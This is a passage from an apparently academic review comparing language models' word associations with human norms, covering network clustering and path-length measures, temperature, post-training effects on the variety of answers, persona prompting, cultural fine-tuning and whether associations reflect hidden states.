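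*Local network growth* (2026) attributes this to a bias in the measure. In all the networks it examines, the standard coefficient falls roughly in proportion to 1/*k*, so well-connected words look less clustered. A correction by Soffer and Vazquez counts only the links that the neighbours could have, given how many links each one has in total. If C and D are rare words whose only link is to the cue, the only possible link among the four neighbours is the one between A and B, and the corrected coefficient is 1 in the human network as well as in the model's. With the correction, most of the fall with *k* disappears, although real networks remain clustered. The published averages don't show how much of the difference Xiao and colleagues found would remain after the correction.

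Low entropy does not always come with high clustering, though. In *Quantifying the Structure of Free Association Networks Across the Life Span*, Dubossarsky, De Deyne and Hills studied the associations of more than 8,000 people aged 10 to 84. Entropy, clustering and average path length all fell during early life and rose again in old age. They checked that the growing number of different words did not produce this pattern. A similar check would show whether the models' higher clustering results only from their giving fewer different answers.

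### Networks of different size and density

The average path length is the other common measure of a whole network. It is the number of links on the shortest route between two words, averaged over all pairs:

$$L=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(i,j)$$

where *N* is the number of words and *d(i,j)* is the length of the shortest route. Like clustering, it depends on how many words the network has and how many links there are per word.

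Networks with links placed at random show the effect of size and density alone. According to *Tuning clustering in random networks with arbitrary degree distributions*, the expected clustering of such a network is the average number of links per word, *k*, divided by the number of words, *N*. Its average path length is roughly ln *N* / ln *k*. The filtered LWOW networks have about 26 links per word for people and 8 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A random network with the human figures would have an average path of about 3.1 links, and one with Haiku's figures about 4.6. If a researcher found that paths were 50% longer in Haiku's network than in the human one, the reason could simply be that Haiku's has fewer links per word, with no difference in how concepts are organised.

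A common remedy is to divide each measure by its value in a random network of the same size. For example, Aeschbach and colleagues found a clustering coefficient of 0.14 in the German association network and 0.01 in a random one, so the words are far more clustered than they would be by chance. This method works well for showing that a network has some structure, but less well for comparing two networks, because the random values also depend on size and density. If the human and Haiku networks both had a coefficient of 0.1, the human one would be about 93 times its random value and Haiku's about 188 times.

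The problem is well known in brain research, where scientists compare networks of connected regions. In *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory*, van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer (2010) simulated networks of known types with different numbers of nodes and links. Normalising the measures, by dividing them by their values in random networks, made path lengths more comparable but clustering less so. The small-world index, which divides normalised clustering by normalised path length, was affected most. A high index means that a network combines tight clusters with short routes between them. For the same human brains, the index was 7.84 when the data were divided into 998 regions and 1.84 when they were divided into 66.

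Zhang and Ma applied this index to human and model associations. They compared each network with 100 random ones in which every word kept its number of links, a stricter baseline than fully random links. All the networks had an index above 1, the usual sign of a small-world network, and Haiku's index was markedly higher than the others. Haiku also gave the narrowest range of words. Its high index may reflect an unusual organisation of its associations, or just a smaller and sparser network. The stricter baseline does not rule out the second explanation, since van Wijk and colleagues found that using it made little difference in their simulations.

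A researcher can instead trim the networks until they have the same words and the same number of links. This removes the effects of size and density but changes the data. Cutting the human LWOW network to the number of links in Haiku's would discard about 80% of it, including many genuine weak associations. van Wijk and colleagues found no method that is completely free of bias and suggest using trimmed and untrimmed networks side by side. *A Tutorial in Connectome Analysis* (2011) adds that normalisation breaks down when one network is very dense. If 60% of all possible links exist, clustering can never be two or three times the random value. This problem doesn't affect word networks, which have only about 0.1% of their possible links.

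These difficulties may help explain why studies disagree about whether models' networks are more clustered than people's. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) compared people with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on naming words that begin with a given letter, and limited both networks to the same 197 words. The human network was more clustered (0.42 against 0.37) and had longer paths (5.32 links against 4.40). *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) also found that GPT-4o's network was less clustered than the human one, but GPT-4o's had the longer paths. In *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge*, only the human association networks were more clustered than random networks with the same number of links per word, though the study used just one small Qwen model, and only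 as a baseline.

All three disagree with Xiao and colleagues on clustering, and the first two disagree with each other on path length. The studies also differ in their models, tasks and ways of building the networks, so correcting for density might not reconcile their results. The evidence does not yet support any general claim that language models' associations are more or less clustered than people's.

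### Why the measures disagree

Even measures that don't use networks can rank the same models differently. The table adds two imaginary models to the example. The second model gives none of the human answers, but its own answers have the same percentages as the human ones. The third gives all four human answers, but with A and B swapped. For the KL divergence, missing answers are given a probability of 0.001.

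| Model's answers | Same top answer as people | Share of the four human answers it gives | Entropy (people: 1.85) | KL from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 9, B 1 | Yes | 50% | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| W 4, X 3, Y 2, Z 1 | No | 0% | 1.85 | 8.1 |
| B 4, A 3, C 2, D 1 | No | 100% | 1.85 | 0.04 |

Only the first model has the same top answer as people, but it is also the only one whose entropy doesn't match theirs. KL divergence ranks the third model as by far the closest to people, which seems the most sensible result here. However, the first model would score almost as badly as the second if the researcher had used a small enough value for the first model's missing answers and kept 0.001 for the second's. Published KL figures from different studies can also differ because the researchers chose different values for missing answers.

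GPT-4o and Llama seem to resemble the first model. They give many of the common human answers, which is enough to get relatedness right, but leave out much of the rest. Leaving out those answers would lower their entropy and raise their KL divergence, and could also raise their clustering and weaken their predictions of response times. If this shortage of different answers explains all four results, they are closer to one finding than to four. Xiao and colleagues instead treat them as several signs that the models lack the depth and range of human associations, and suggest that a lack of sensory experience may be the cause. Temperature or instruction tuning could cause the shortage just as well.

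A researcher could test whether GPT-4o's low variety explains its other differences from humans by altering the human data. For each cue, they would raise the human percentages to some power and rescale them, as a lower temperature does, until the entropy matched GPT-4o's. They would then draw new answers from these percentages and recalculate the other measures. If the clustering, KL divergence and correlations with response times matched GPT-4o's, low variety would be a sufficient explanation. Any remaining differences would have to come from which words GPT-4o associates with each other.

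## Comparing one model with a hundred people

SWOW's hundred answers to a cue come from different people, while a model's hundred all come from one model under one prompt. Researchers apply the same formulas to both sets, but the answers vary for different reasons.

In the earlier example, 40% of people answer the cue with A, 30% with B, 20% with C and 10% with D. Each person might give the same answer every time, or everyone might answer A on 40% of occasions, B on 30% and so on. One answer per person can't distinguish these possibilities. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since Galton went through his list four times and repeated many of his ideas, but far from all of them.

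A model's hundred answers are all draws from a single set of probabilities. To see what this changes, it helps to split entropy into two parts. If person *i* answers with probabilities $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over *n* people, then

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(p_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i KL(p_i\|\bar p)$$

The entropy terms measure variation within people, and the KL terms measure variation between them. The example's total of 1.85 bits is all between people if each person always gives the same answer, and all within people if everyone has the same probability of giving each answer. For repeated runs of one model, the variation between respondents is zero, and it stays zero when a higher temperature makes the model less predictable. "Diversity" can therefore mean disagreement among people or unpredictability in a single model.

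### How many observations a model provides

Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns against treating 1,000 outputs from one model as 1,000 participants, because this makes confidence intervals too narrow. Whether the intervals are too narrow depends on the question. A hundred runs of Llama under one prompt are a fair sample of its responses to that prompt. But they are a sample of only one model if the question is about language models in general, and of only one prompt if it is about how Llama responds to reasonable prompts.

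Suppose Llama answers *beach* with *sand* about half the time, but the percentage varies between wordings of the prompt with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a researcher tries *k* wordings with *m* runs each, the standard error of the average is roughly

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{k}+\frac{0.25}{km}}$$

With one wording and 100 runs, the uncertainty is 11 percentage points, although the usual formula, which ignores wording, gives 5. With 10,000 runs of the same wording, the formula gives 0.5 points, but the real uncertainty is still 10. Splitting 100 runs evenly across ten wordings reduces it to 6 points. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to plan sample sizes around independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the number of responses. By that standard, Xiao and colleagues' million trials per model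 give very precise estimates, but only for two models under one style of prompt.

Low variation in a model's answers can also inflate effect sizes. Psychologists often calculate an effect size by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. If the averages differ by one point, the effect size is 0.5 when people's answers have a standard deviation of two points, but 5 when a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.2. Lin gives the example of a statistically significant shift in moral ratings when all the ratings lie within 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

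### Variety and typicality at four temperatures

Rodriguez and colleagues carried out the most careful study of how temperature affects word associations. They drew 500 cues at random from SWOW and kept 490 after removing those that had no response from people or from a model. They ran every cue 100 times at each of four temperatures (0.3, 1, 1.5 and 2) on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B, for a total of 588,000 trials. The prompt, taken from LWOW, asked for three words, but the analysis used only the first.

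Variety here is the number of different first responses to each cue. People gave an average of 38.4 per cue, almost the same as the 38.6 for all of SWOW, so the 490 cues seem representative.

Their second measure, typicality, shows how popular a model's answers are among people. Each response gets a standardised score:

$$z(c,r)=\frac{s(c,r)-\bar s(c)}{SD(c)}$$

Here *s* is the response's associative strength in the human data. The mean and standard deviation are calculated over all the different human responses to that cue. A response that no person gave has a strength of zero. The model's typicality for the cue is the average score of its hundred answers.

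In the example with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.11. The scores are 1.34 for A, 0.45 for B, −0.45 for C and −1.34 for D. The people's answers average 0.45. A model that answers A nine times out of ten and B once averages 1.25, nearly three times as much. The human average is therefore a reference point rather than a maximum, since a model's answers can be more typical than people's.

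The table shows the average number of different responses per cue, with typicality in brackets. The human figures are 38.4 and 1.67.

| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.9 (1.62) | 14.5 (1.50) | 24.6 (0.97) | 33.8 (0.63) |
| Llama | 1.5 (2.07) | 6.8 (1.81) | 16.5 (1.41) | 27.5 (1.00) |
| Qwen | 1.1 (2.60) | 1.4 (2.56) | 1.8 (2.52) | 2.6 (2.47) |

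Every increase in temperature adds variety and lowers typicality, and no setting matches people on both. Mistral comes close to human typicality at temperature 1 but gives fewer than half as many different answers as people do. At temperature 2 it nearly reaches human variety, but its typicality falls to 0.63.

This trade-off is expected, because raising the temperature flattens a model's probabilities without changing their order. The extra answers therefore come from words that had low probability, including some that people would not give. Mistral's results at temperature 2 fit this explanation. The model gave fewer different answers per cue than people did, but more different words over all 490 cues (9,749 against 9,175), because people repeated words across cues more often.

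The models also differ in ways that temperature does not explain. Qwen at temperature 2 and Mistral at 0.3 have about the same variety, but Qwen's typicality is 2.47 and Mistral's is 1.62. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that size may be the reason, since Qwen has over four times as many parameters as Mistral. But the study covers only three models, each from a different developer, so differences in training could explain the gap just as well.

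They describe Qwen as a single prototypical person who gives the answers that many people give. They add that no such person exists, and the figures support this. Someone who gave the most common response to every cue would be very unusual. Qwen's typicality also varies widely from cue to cue, with a standard deviation of 2.03 at temperature 1, compared with 0.60 for people. For some cues its typicality is negative, meaning it keeps repeating an answer that few or no people give.

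Two other properties of the answers hardly changed with temperature. People and models both tended to answer rare cues with more common words and very common cues with rarer ones. Across distinct cue-response pairs, people's responses were on average exactly as frequent as the cues, while Qwen's were nearly five times as frequent. Both people and models also answered abstract cues with more concrete words. A model can thus reproduce general tendencies of human associations even when it gives only one or two answers to each cue.

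The results also limit what we can conclude from LWOW, whose creators did not state the temperature. Temperature alone changed the variety of Mistral's answers by a factor of twelve. LWOW's models gave fewer different answers than people, but without the temperature we can't tell how much of that gap comes from the models and how much from the setting.

### Why high agreement can mislead

A natural test of a humanlike model is whether its answer matches that of a randomly chosen person. Suppose the answers have shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$ among people, with $p_1$ the largest. A respondent who always gives the commonest answer matches a random person with probability $p_1$. Two random people match if both say the first word, or both say the second, and so on, which has probability

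$$\sum_i p_i^2\;\le\; p_1\sum_i p_i \;=\; p_1$$

The inequality holds because no share is larger than $p_1$. The two sides are equal only if all the answers people give are equally common. With shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the repetitive respondent matches a person 40% of the time, while two people match each other 30% of the time.

For *beach*, Qwen always answered *sand*, which 47% of people also gave. People gave 30 different words in all, so two people would match between 23% and 29% of the time, depending on how the other answers were distributed. Qwen therefore matches a person much more often than another person would. But Rodriguez and colleagues point out that Mistral, which gave *sand* about as often as people did, is far more like the group.

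If a model's probabilities are *q*, its chance of matching a person is $\sum_i p_iq_i$, which can never exceed $p_1$ either. A developer who wanted the highest possible agreement would train the model to give the same answer every time. To prevent this, a researcher can also count how often the model agrees with itself:

$$\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2=\sum_i p_i^2+\sum_i q_i^2-2\sum_i p_iq_i$$

This distance is zero only if the model's percentages are the same as the human ones. In the example, a model that always answers A agrees with itself 100% of the time, so its distance is 0.30 + 1 − 0.80 = 0.50. The model that answers A nine times and B once has a distance of 0.34. A model with the human percentages has a distance of zero, even though it matches people less often than either of these models.

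### Closer to people than people are to each other

Durstewitz found the same pattern with a measure based on meaning instead of exact matches. He chose 25 sensitive concepts about violence, discrimination, mental health and technology, and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 20 times for three associations with each, at a temperature of 0.7. He converted the responses into sentences and then vectors, as he had done with people's responses, and compared how far Gemini's vectors were from people's with how far people's vectors were from each other.

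For 22 of the 25 concepts, Gemini was on average closer to a person than people were to each other. For *gender* and *addiction* there was no reliable difference, and for *suicide* Gemini was further away. For all 25 concepts, the distances between Gemini's own runs varied less than the distances between people, with an average standard deviation of 0.012 for Gemini and 0.042 for people.

The first result sounds like a success for the model, but geometry makes it easy to achieve. Durstewitz measured the distance between two vectors of length 1 as half of one minus their cosine. If *m* is the average of the people's vectors and |*m*| is its length, the expected distance between two random people, and the average distance from people to a respondent who points in the direction of *m*, are

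$$\frac{1-|m|^2}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1-|m|}{2}$$

Because |*m*| is less than 1 whenever people differ, the central respondent is always closer. If |*m*| is 0.7, for example, the distances are 0.255 and 0.15. An imaginary person with perfectly average associations would therefore score better than real people on this test, just as the repetitive respondent does on exact matches. Durstewitz also checked the variation because he recognises this danger. He suggests that training on human preferences may have pulled the model's answers towards the centre, but his experiment does not test this.

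Sentence vectors can be very similar even when the sentences express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study that used high similarity between vectors to claim that language models all write alike. Among answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs still exceeded 0.8, the similarity threshold that the original study had treated as convergence. Durstewitz has a human baseline, which the original study lacked, but all his sentences name the cue and follow the same template, so the vectors may miss differences that counting words would reveal.

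Gemini's results for sensitive concepts may not apply to every model or topic. *Evaluating language model alignment with free associations* (Wulff, Hussain and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with SWOW and found poor alignment on controversial topics such as religion and nationality. GPT-4 Turbo also represented some demographic groups better than others. *The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025) found only moderate overlap between people's and models' associations to emotional words. The models' answers were more predictable than people's and tended to exaggerate the emotion in the cue.

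### Giving each model one vote

Another way to deal with the mismatch is to treat each model as one respondent and compare a group of models with a group of people. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, did this with 105 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models had to name a member of a category ("Name a tree"), which is a narrower task than free association. Each model answered most of the 96 prompts eight times.

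*Oak* made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, compared with 31% of people's first answers in published norms. In 18 of the 20 categories with human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. On average, the top answer accounted for 69% of the models' responses and 36% of people's.

These figures mix variation within models and variation between them. For 14 categories, Parikh therefore counted only each model's most frequent answer. The top answer then made up 75% of the models' answers, against 34% of people's. The models' answers were as varied as if they had been split evenly among 2.2 options, and the human answers as if among 8.9. So the models' lack of variety as a group is not only due to each one repeating itself.

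The human norms come from American students who, in about 2004, listed as many members of each category as they could, which differs from the procedure used with the models. The 105 models are also not independent respondents. Models from the same family shared particular rare answers more often than expected by chance under Parikh's statistical model, so the effective number of respondents must be smaller than 105, though nobody knows by how much.

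Some models consistently gave unusual answers. Claude Fable 5 named *gouda* as a cheese in all eight runs, while most models said *cheddar*. Other models differed from the majority mainly because they sampled more widely, and they moved towards the common answers when Parikh set the temperature to zero. Counting the different answers a model gives over repeated runs would give a high score to these models but not to Fable, which resembles a person with an unusual preference rather than one who answers unpredictably.

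Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the requested temperature, and so do other models. When Parikh set the temperature to zero, 47 of the 105 services returned answers as varied as before, including the services for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

### Does post-training reduce variety?

After learning to predict text, a model goes through post-training, which usually has two main parts. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning. The second is preference training, in which the model learns to produce the kind of answer that people or other models have rated more highly. Researchers often call preference training alignment.

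In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether alignment reduces variety by comparing five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In most pairs, both models had supervised fine-tuning but only one also had preference training. Their design separates variation within respondents from variation between them, which SWOW cannot do.

In the human version of their first task, people chose the colour they most associated with a word, such as *chalk* or *obligation*, from 88 options, and later chose again. The models gave a colour code twice for each of 199 words, as 150 simulated people. For each word, Murthy and colleagues compared the distance between a respondent's two colours with the average distance between the colours of different respondents:

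$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(i)-\Delta E_{\text{population}}(i)|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If people have different but stable associations, each person's two colours will be close together, while different people's colours will be far apart. The human score was 15.82, and no model scored near that.

Aligned models scored 0.495 lower than their partners on average. The difference is statistically significant, but if 0.495 is in the same units as the score, it is only about 3% of the human value, so alignment explains little of the gap between models and people in this task.

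The score is flawed because random answers can raise it. Suppose every simulated person chooses black or white twice by tossing a coin, and the distance between the two colours is 100. Half of them choose the same colour twice, with an internal distance of 0, and half choose different colours, with an internal distance of 100. The average distance between people is 50. Every respondent then differs from this average by 50, and the score is 35, more than twice the human value, although all the respondents choose in the same way. The models' low scores are therefore stronger evidence that their simulated respondents differ little, but a higher score need not reflect real differences between respondents.

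The same flaw complicates the comparison of remedies. Murthy and colleagues tried raising the temperature and adding text before the question. The text was a description of a person, an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, or a scrambled Wikipedia sentence. Adding text increased the score more than a higher temperature did, and they report that the unrelated and scrambled sentences increased it more than the descriptions of people. A scrambled sentence hardly gives a model a distinct point of view, so the increase is probably noise.

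Their second task is less open to this objection. Respondents judged, for example, whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and a statistical model estimated whether they shared one concept or had several. Among people, the probability of more than one concept was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models had much lower values and did not show the increase for politicians. Alignment reduced the probability by 0.079, a larger share of the human value than in the colour task. Yet two simulated people agreed with each other no more often than two real people did. The models gave varied answers, but the answers did not fall into groups with consistent views.

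Since most of the pairs differ only in preference training, they can't show what supervised fine-tuning does. Parikh studied this using models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. The table shows the average entropy, in bits, of the models' answers to the 96 category prompts.

| Model | Before post-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
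|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

Most of the loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning, which would explain why Murthy and colleagues found only a small effect of alignment on colours. Part of the drop comes from learning to answer at all, because a model without post-training may continue the text with something other than an answer. But Parikh also compared the probabilities of about six common answers in each category, which avoids this problem. Before post-training, the models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning did not increase that percentage in OLMo 3.1 32B but made the popular answer more probable, so it seems to have strengthened a tendency the model already had.

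Variety falls at different stages in different models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of OLMo 3 and found that the training data mattered as well as the method. Variety fell most during supervised fine-tuning when the examples came from only two other models, and during preference training when they came from a broader range of sources.

Reasoning before answering may also narrow the answers. Parikh tested 25 models in which users can switch reasoning off, and 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Comparisons between models and people should therefore report this setting along with the temperature.

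The studies of training stages used category names and other tasks, not word associations. A direct test would be to give SWOW cues to the OLMo models after each stage. If instruction tuning makes the answers less varied, the drop in variety should appear between the first two columns of the table.

### Asking for variety

Prompting is the easiest remedy, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably increased the measured diversity of models' writing. However, the new answers may still be very similar. When Parikh changed "Name a fruit" to "Name an unusual fruit", 44 models gave 12 different fruits instead of four, but 44% of the answers were *durian* and 34% were *rambutan*.

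A prompt can also ask the model to answer as a member of a group. Xiao and colleagues' personas mostly failed to reproduce differences between people with different levels of education. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) studied the problem with four Rorschach inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art instead of words. Because these pictures have no agreed meaning, a model can't simply recall what people usually associate with them.

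In one study, 300 people each looked at four pictures and gave three objects, three concepts and a feeling for each picture. Separate groups of 300 people predicted what members of two social groups would answer, such as Republicans and Democrats or introverts and extroverts. GPT-4o mini and a version of Llama 3.2 did the same tasks at four temperature settings. When giving their own responses rather than predictions, the models received a persona such as "You are a Republican".

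The models' responses always had lower entropy than people's. To measure how much the groups differed, Zhao and colleagues had the same two models guess, from the words alone, which group the words came from. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the range of accuracy across five pairs of groups and both models.

| Respondents | Own responses | Predictions about groups |
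|---|---|---|
| People | 46.0–60.0% | 57.4–79.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5–82.8% | 71.0–99.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 55.6–83.6% | 71.5–97.2% |

People from different groups hardly differed in what they saw, but other people expected them to differ, and the models predicted much larger differences. Zhao and colleagues call this stereotype hallucination, because the predictions neither matched real differences between people nor exaggerated the models' own first responses. A researcher who used such predictions to add variety would get false differences between groups and too little variation within each group.

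The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because the models did the guessing. A model can easily recognise stereotypes like its own, but may miss real differences that don't fit them. A classifier trained on the human responses might have separated the human groups better. People making predictions were also told, falsely, that research had found differences between the groups, which must have encouraged them to invent some.

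Zhao and colleagues then gave GPT-4o mini a person's actual responses to three pictures and had it predict the response to a fourth. They call this fine-tuning in the abstract, but they only put the responses into the prompt. The predictions varied more than those from personas but less than people's own answers. They conclude that the limitation comes from the architecture of language models. Results from two fairly small models are not enough to support that, especially since the OLMo results show that variety can change greatly during training while the architecture stays the same.

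### Training on cultural norms

A more direct remedy is to train a model on people's associations. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, used 881 cues that occur in both the English and the Chinese SWOW norms. They divided the human answers into four sets, one each from the United States, Britain, Australia with New Zealand, and China. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 70% of the cues and tested both models on the rest.

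Their method, CultureSteer, adds a small adjustment for each culture to the vector *h* from which the model predicts its next word:

$$h_c=h+0.001\,hW_c$$

The table of numbers $W_c$ is different for each culture, and the model learns it from that culture's associations.

To test a model, Dai and colleagues had it rank possible responses by probability and checked which human responses appeared near the top. A culture's most common response counts as 1, the second most common as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on. If people gave four responses and only the first and third appear near the top of the model's list, its score is (1 + 1/3)/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or 64%.

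The table shows the scores for the ten highest-ranked words. The third column of scores comes from training on the human answers without the separate adjustment for each culture.

| Model and culture | No training | Prompt names the culture | Trained on associations | CultureSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, United States | 29.3 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 67.6 |
| Llama, China | 18.4 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 27.3 |
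| Qwen, United States | 26.2 | 39.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen, China | 17.2 | 31.8 | 33.5 | 44.9 |

Training helps, even with cues the model had not seen. But most of the improvement comes from learning to do word association rather than from learning about a culture. For Llama and the United States, the score rose by 38 points, and the cultural adjustment contributed three of them. The main exception is Qwen and China, where it contributed 11 of 28 points.

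Before training, both models scored highest for the United States, then Britain, then Australia and New Zealand, and lowest for China. Dai and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards American culture. That may be right, but about half of the English SWOW volunteers are American, and the group from Australia and New Zealand is small. With fewer people, the order of the responses depends more on chance, so it would be harder to predict even for an unbiased model.

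The score also depends only on how the model ranks the words, so a model that gives its top word 99% of the time can score as well as one that spreads its answers as people do. Changing the temperature after training would not change the ranking, so it would not change the score. CultureSteer may have taught the models which words people give but not how often people give each one.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in tasks other than word association, fine-tuning can also bring the variety of a model's output closer to a target, whether it started too low or too high. For word associations, a researcher could train a model on the percentage of people who gave each answer, sample a hundred answers to each new cue, and check both the number of different answers and how often each one occurs. Even a perfect match would not show that the model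 can reproduce individual members of the group. To test that, the researcher would need to have people answer the same cues more than once and check whether simulated people were just as consistent.

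## Whether associations reveal a model's internal representations

Psychologists infer from similar responses that two concepts are close together in memory. Researchers can test the same inference on an open model because they can examine its hidden states. Schiekiera and colleagues tested it on eight instruction-tuned models, using 5,000 common English nouns and more than 17.5 million trials.

### Two tables of similarities

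The researchers collected answers in two ways. In free association, a model gave five single words for each cue, repeated 126 times at a temperature of 0.7. In forced choice, it received a cue with a list of up to 16 other nouns and picked the two most similar or closely related to the cue. For each cue, the researchers shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and split them into 313 lists, so every noun was a candidate exactly once. Each task produced about 630 answers per cue.

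The answers go into a table with a row for each cue and a column for each response. Here is an invented one with three cues and ten answers each:

| Cue | sea | sand | nurse | money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beach | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| coast | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| doctor | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The cosine between two rows measures how similar the responses to their cues are. *Beach* and *doctor* have a cosine of 0.08, but only because both drew *money*, as every cue did. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore used PPMI weights, as De Deyne and colleagues did for the human norms. These weights reduce *money* to zero, so the cosine between *beach* and *doctor* also falls to zero. *Beach* and *coast* still have a cosine of 0.81.

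A second table holds the similarities between hidden states. A word's hidden state depends on the text before it, so the researchers recorded it in four contexts: the question "What is the meaning of the word beach?", the instructions for free association, the instructions for forced choice, and sentences from web pages. For the last context, they averaged over 50 sentences.

Raw hidden states are awkward to compare because they all point in roughly the same direction. Suppose the vectors for *beach*, *coast* and *doctor* are (12, 1), (11, −1) and (7, 0). All three cosines are then at least 0.98, and the words look nearly identical. Subtracting the average vector, (10, 0), leaves (2, 1), (1, −1) and (−3, 0), which differ clearly:

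| Word pair | Similarity of responses | Similarity of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| beach, coast | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| beach, doctor | 0 | −0.89 |
| coast, doctor | 0 | −0.71 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns of similarities, which gives 0.99 in this example. The technique, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes its use for comparing brain activity with behaviour, with computational models, and between individuals and species. It suits such comparisons because the two systems need to share only the list of items. A hidden state has thousands of numbers and a row of responses has thousands of counts, but each yields one similarity per pair of words. With 5,000 nouns there are about 12.5 million pairs, of which Schiekiera and colleagues sampled 500,000.

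### How much the answers recover

They compared each model's hidden states with five sets of similarities. Two came from the model's own answers, and two from older sources of word vectors, FastText and BERT. The fifth was the average of the hidden-state similarities in the other seven models. The table gives the mean correlation over all layers, contexts and models. Its last column gives the share of a word's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states that are also among its five nearest in the comparison set.

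| Compared with hidden states | Correlation | Shared among the five nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other models | .74 | 51% |
| Forced choice | .43 | 20% |
| FastText | .20 | 15% |
| Free association | .18 | 18% |
| BERT | .11 | 16% |

By the first measure, word similarities based on free association account for about 3% of the variation in the hidden-state similarities (a correlation of .18, squared), against 18% for forced choice. Similarities from FastText, a separate program trained years earlier, match a model's hidden-state similarities slightly better than those from the model's own free associations do.

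Free association does much better on the second measure. It finds about one in five of a word's closest neighbours, nearly as many as forced choice and more than FastText, where chance would find one in a thousand. The results differ because the two measures cover different pairs. The correlation depends mainly on how well the answers rank distant pairs, since most pairs of nouns drawn at random, such as *beach* and *invoice*, have little to do with each other. Free association seems to show which words are very close but almost nothing about the rest. As the neighbourhood grows from five words to 200, the overlap for forced choice rises to 29%, whereas the overlap for free association is never higher than at five.

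Schiekiera and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers improve predictions of its hidden-state similarities beyond what the other sources provide. They fitted a regression on word pairs from 80% of the vocabulary and used it to predict the similarities of pairs from the remaining 20%. FastText, BERT and the other models' hidden states together explained 56.9% of the variance. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points on average, and adding free association raised it by 0.2 points.

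These gains don't quite fit the reported totals. With both tasks included, the regression explained 58.7%, an improvement of .018, which is less than the gain for forced choice alone. Adding a predictor can worsen predictions for unseen words, but free association on its own slightly improved them. When the researchers repeated the analysis without subtracting the average vector, the combined gain was .010, more than the sum of the separate gains, which were .004 and about zero. The two tasks rank in the same order in both analyses, but differences in the third decimal place mean little. The gains also vary widely from case to case. For Google's Gemma 2, with hidden states averaged over web sentences, the answers added .159, and that one case out of 32 would supply about a fifth of an average gain of .022.

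The regression probably also understates how much free association reveals. It used raw counts because PPMI weights would have let information about the test words leak into the training data. Reweighting improves the match for free association but makes little difference to forced choice, so using raw counts put only free association at a disadvantage. Computing the weights from the training words alone would have avoided both the leak and this disadvantage.

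Schiekiera and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify which of the eight models had produced a cue's similarities to 1,000 other cues. It was right 99.96% of the time with forced choice and 58.7% with free association, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They take this as a sign that forced choice carries structure specific to each model, but that structure need not be semantic. If one model picks from the list less reliably than another, for instance by favouring words near the top, its similarities will be lower overall, and a classifier can detect that. The small gain in the regression suggests that much of what identifies a model has little to do with its hidden states.

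### Too little information or too sparse a table

The .18 has two possible explanations. Free associations may depend on things other than how similar a model's representations of words are, such as which phrases are common in text. *Peanut* elicits *butter* whether or not the two words have similar hidden states. Alternatively, the associations may carry a good deal of information about the hidden states, but the table has too many empty cells to show it.

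Schiekiera and colleagues favour the second explanation, and the data give it some support. Both tasks collected about 630 answers per cue, but those answers were not equally informative. In forced choice each candidate appears once, so the 626 picks are all different words. In free association a model repeated itself, and its 630 answers contained only about 22 different words, although the average model gave 18,621 different words over all cues.

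The effect on overlap is drastic. If two cues draw *n* different responses each, at random, from *V* possible words, they share on average

$$\frac{n^2}{V}$$

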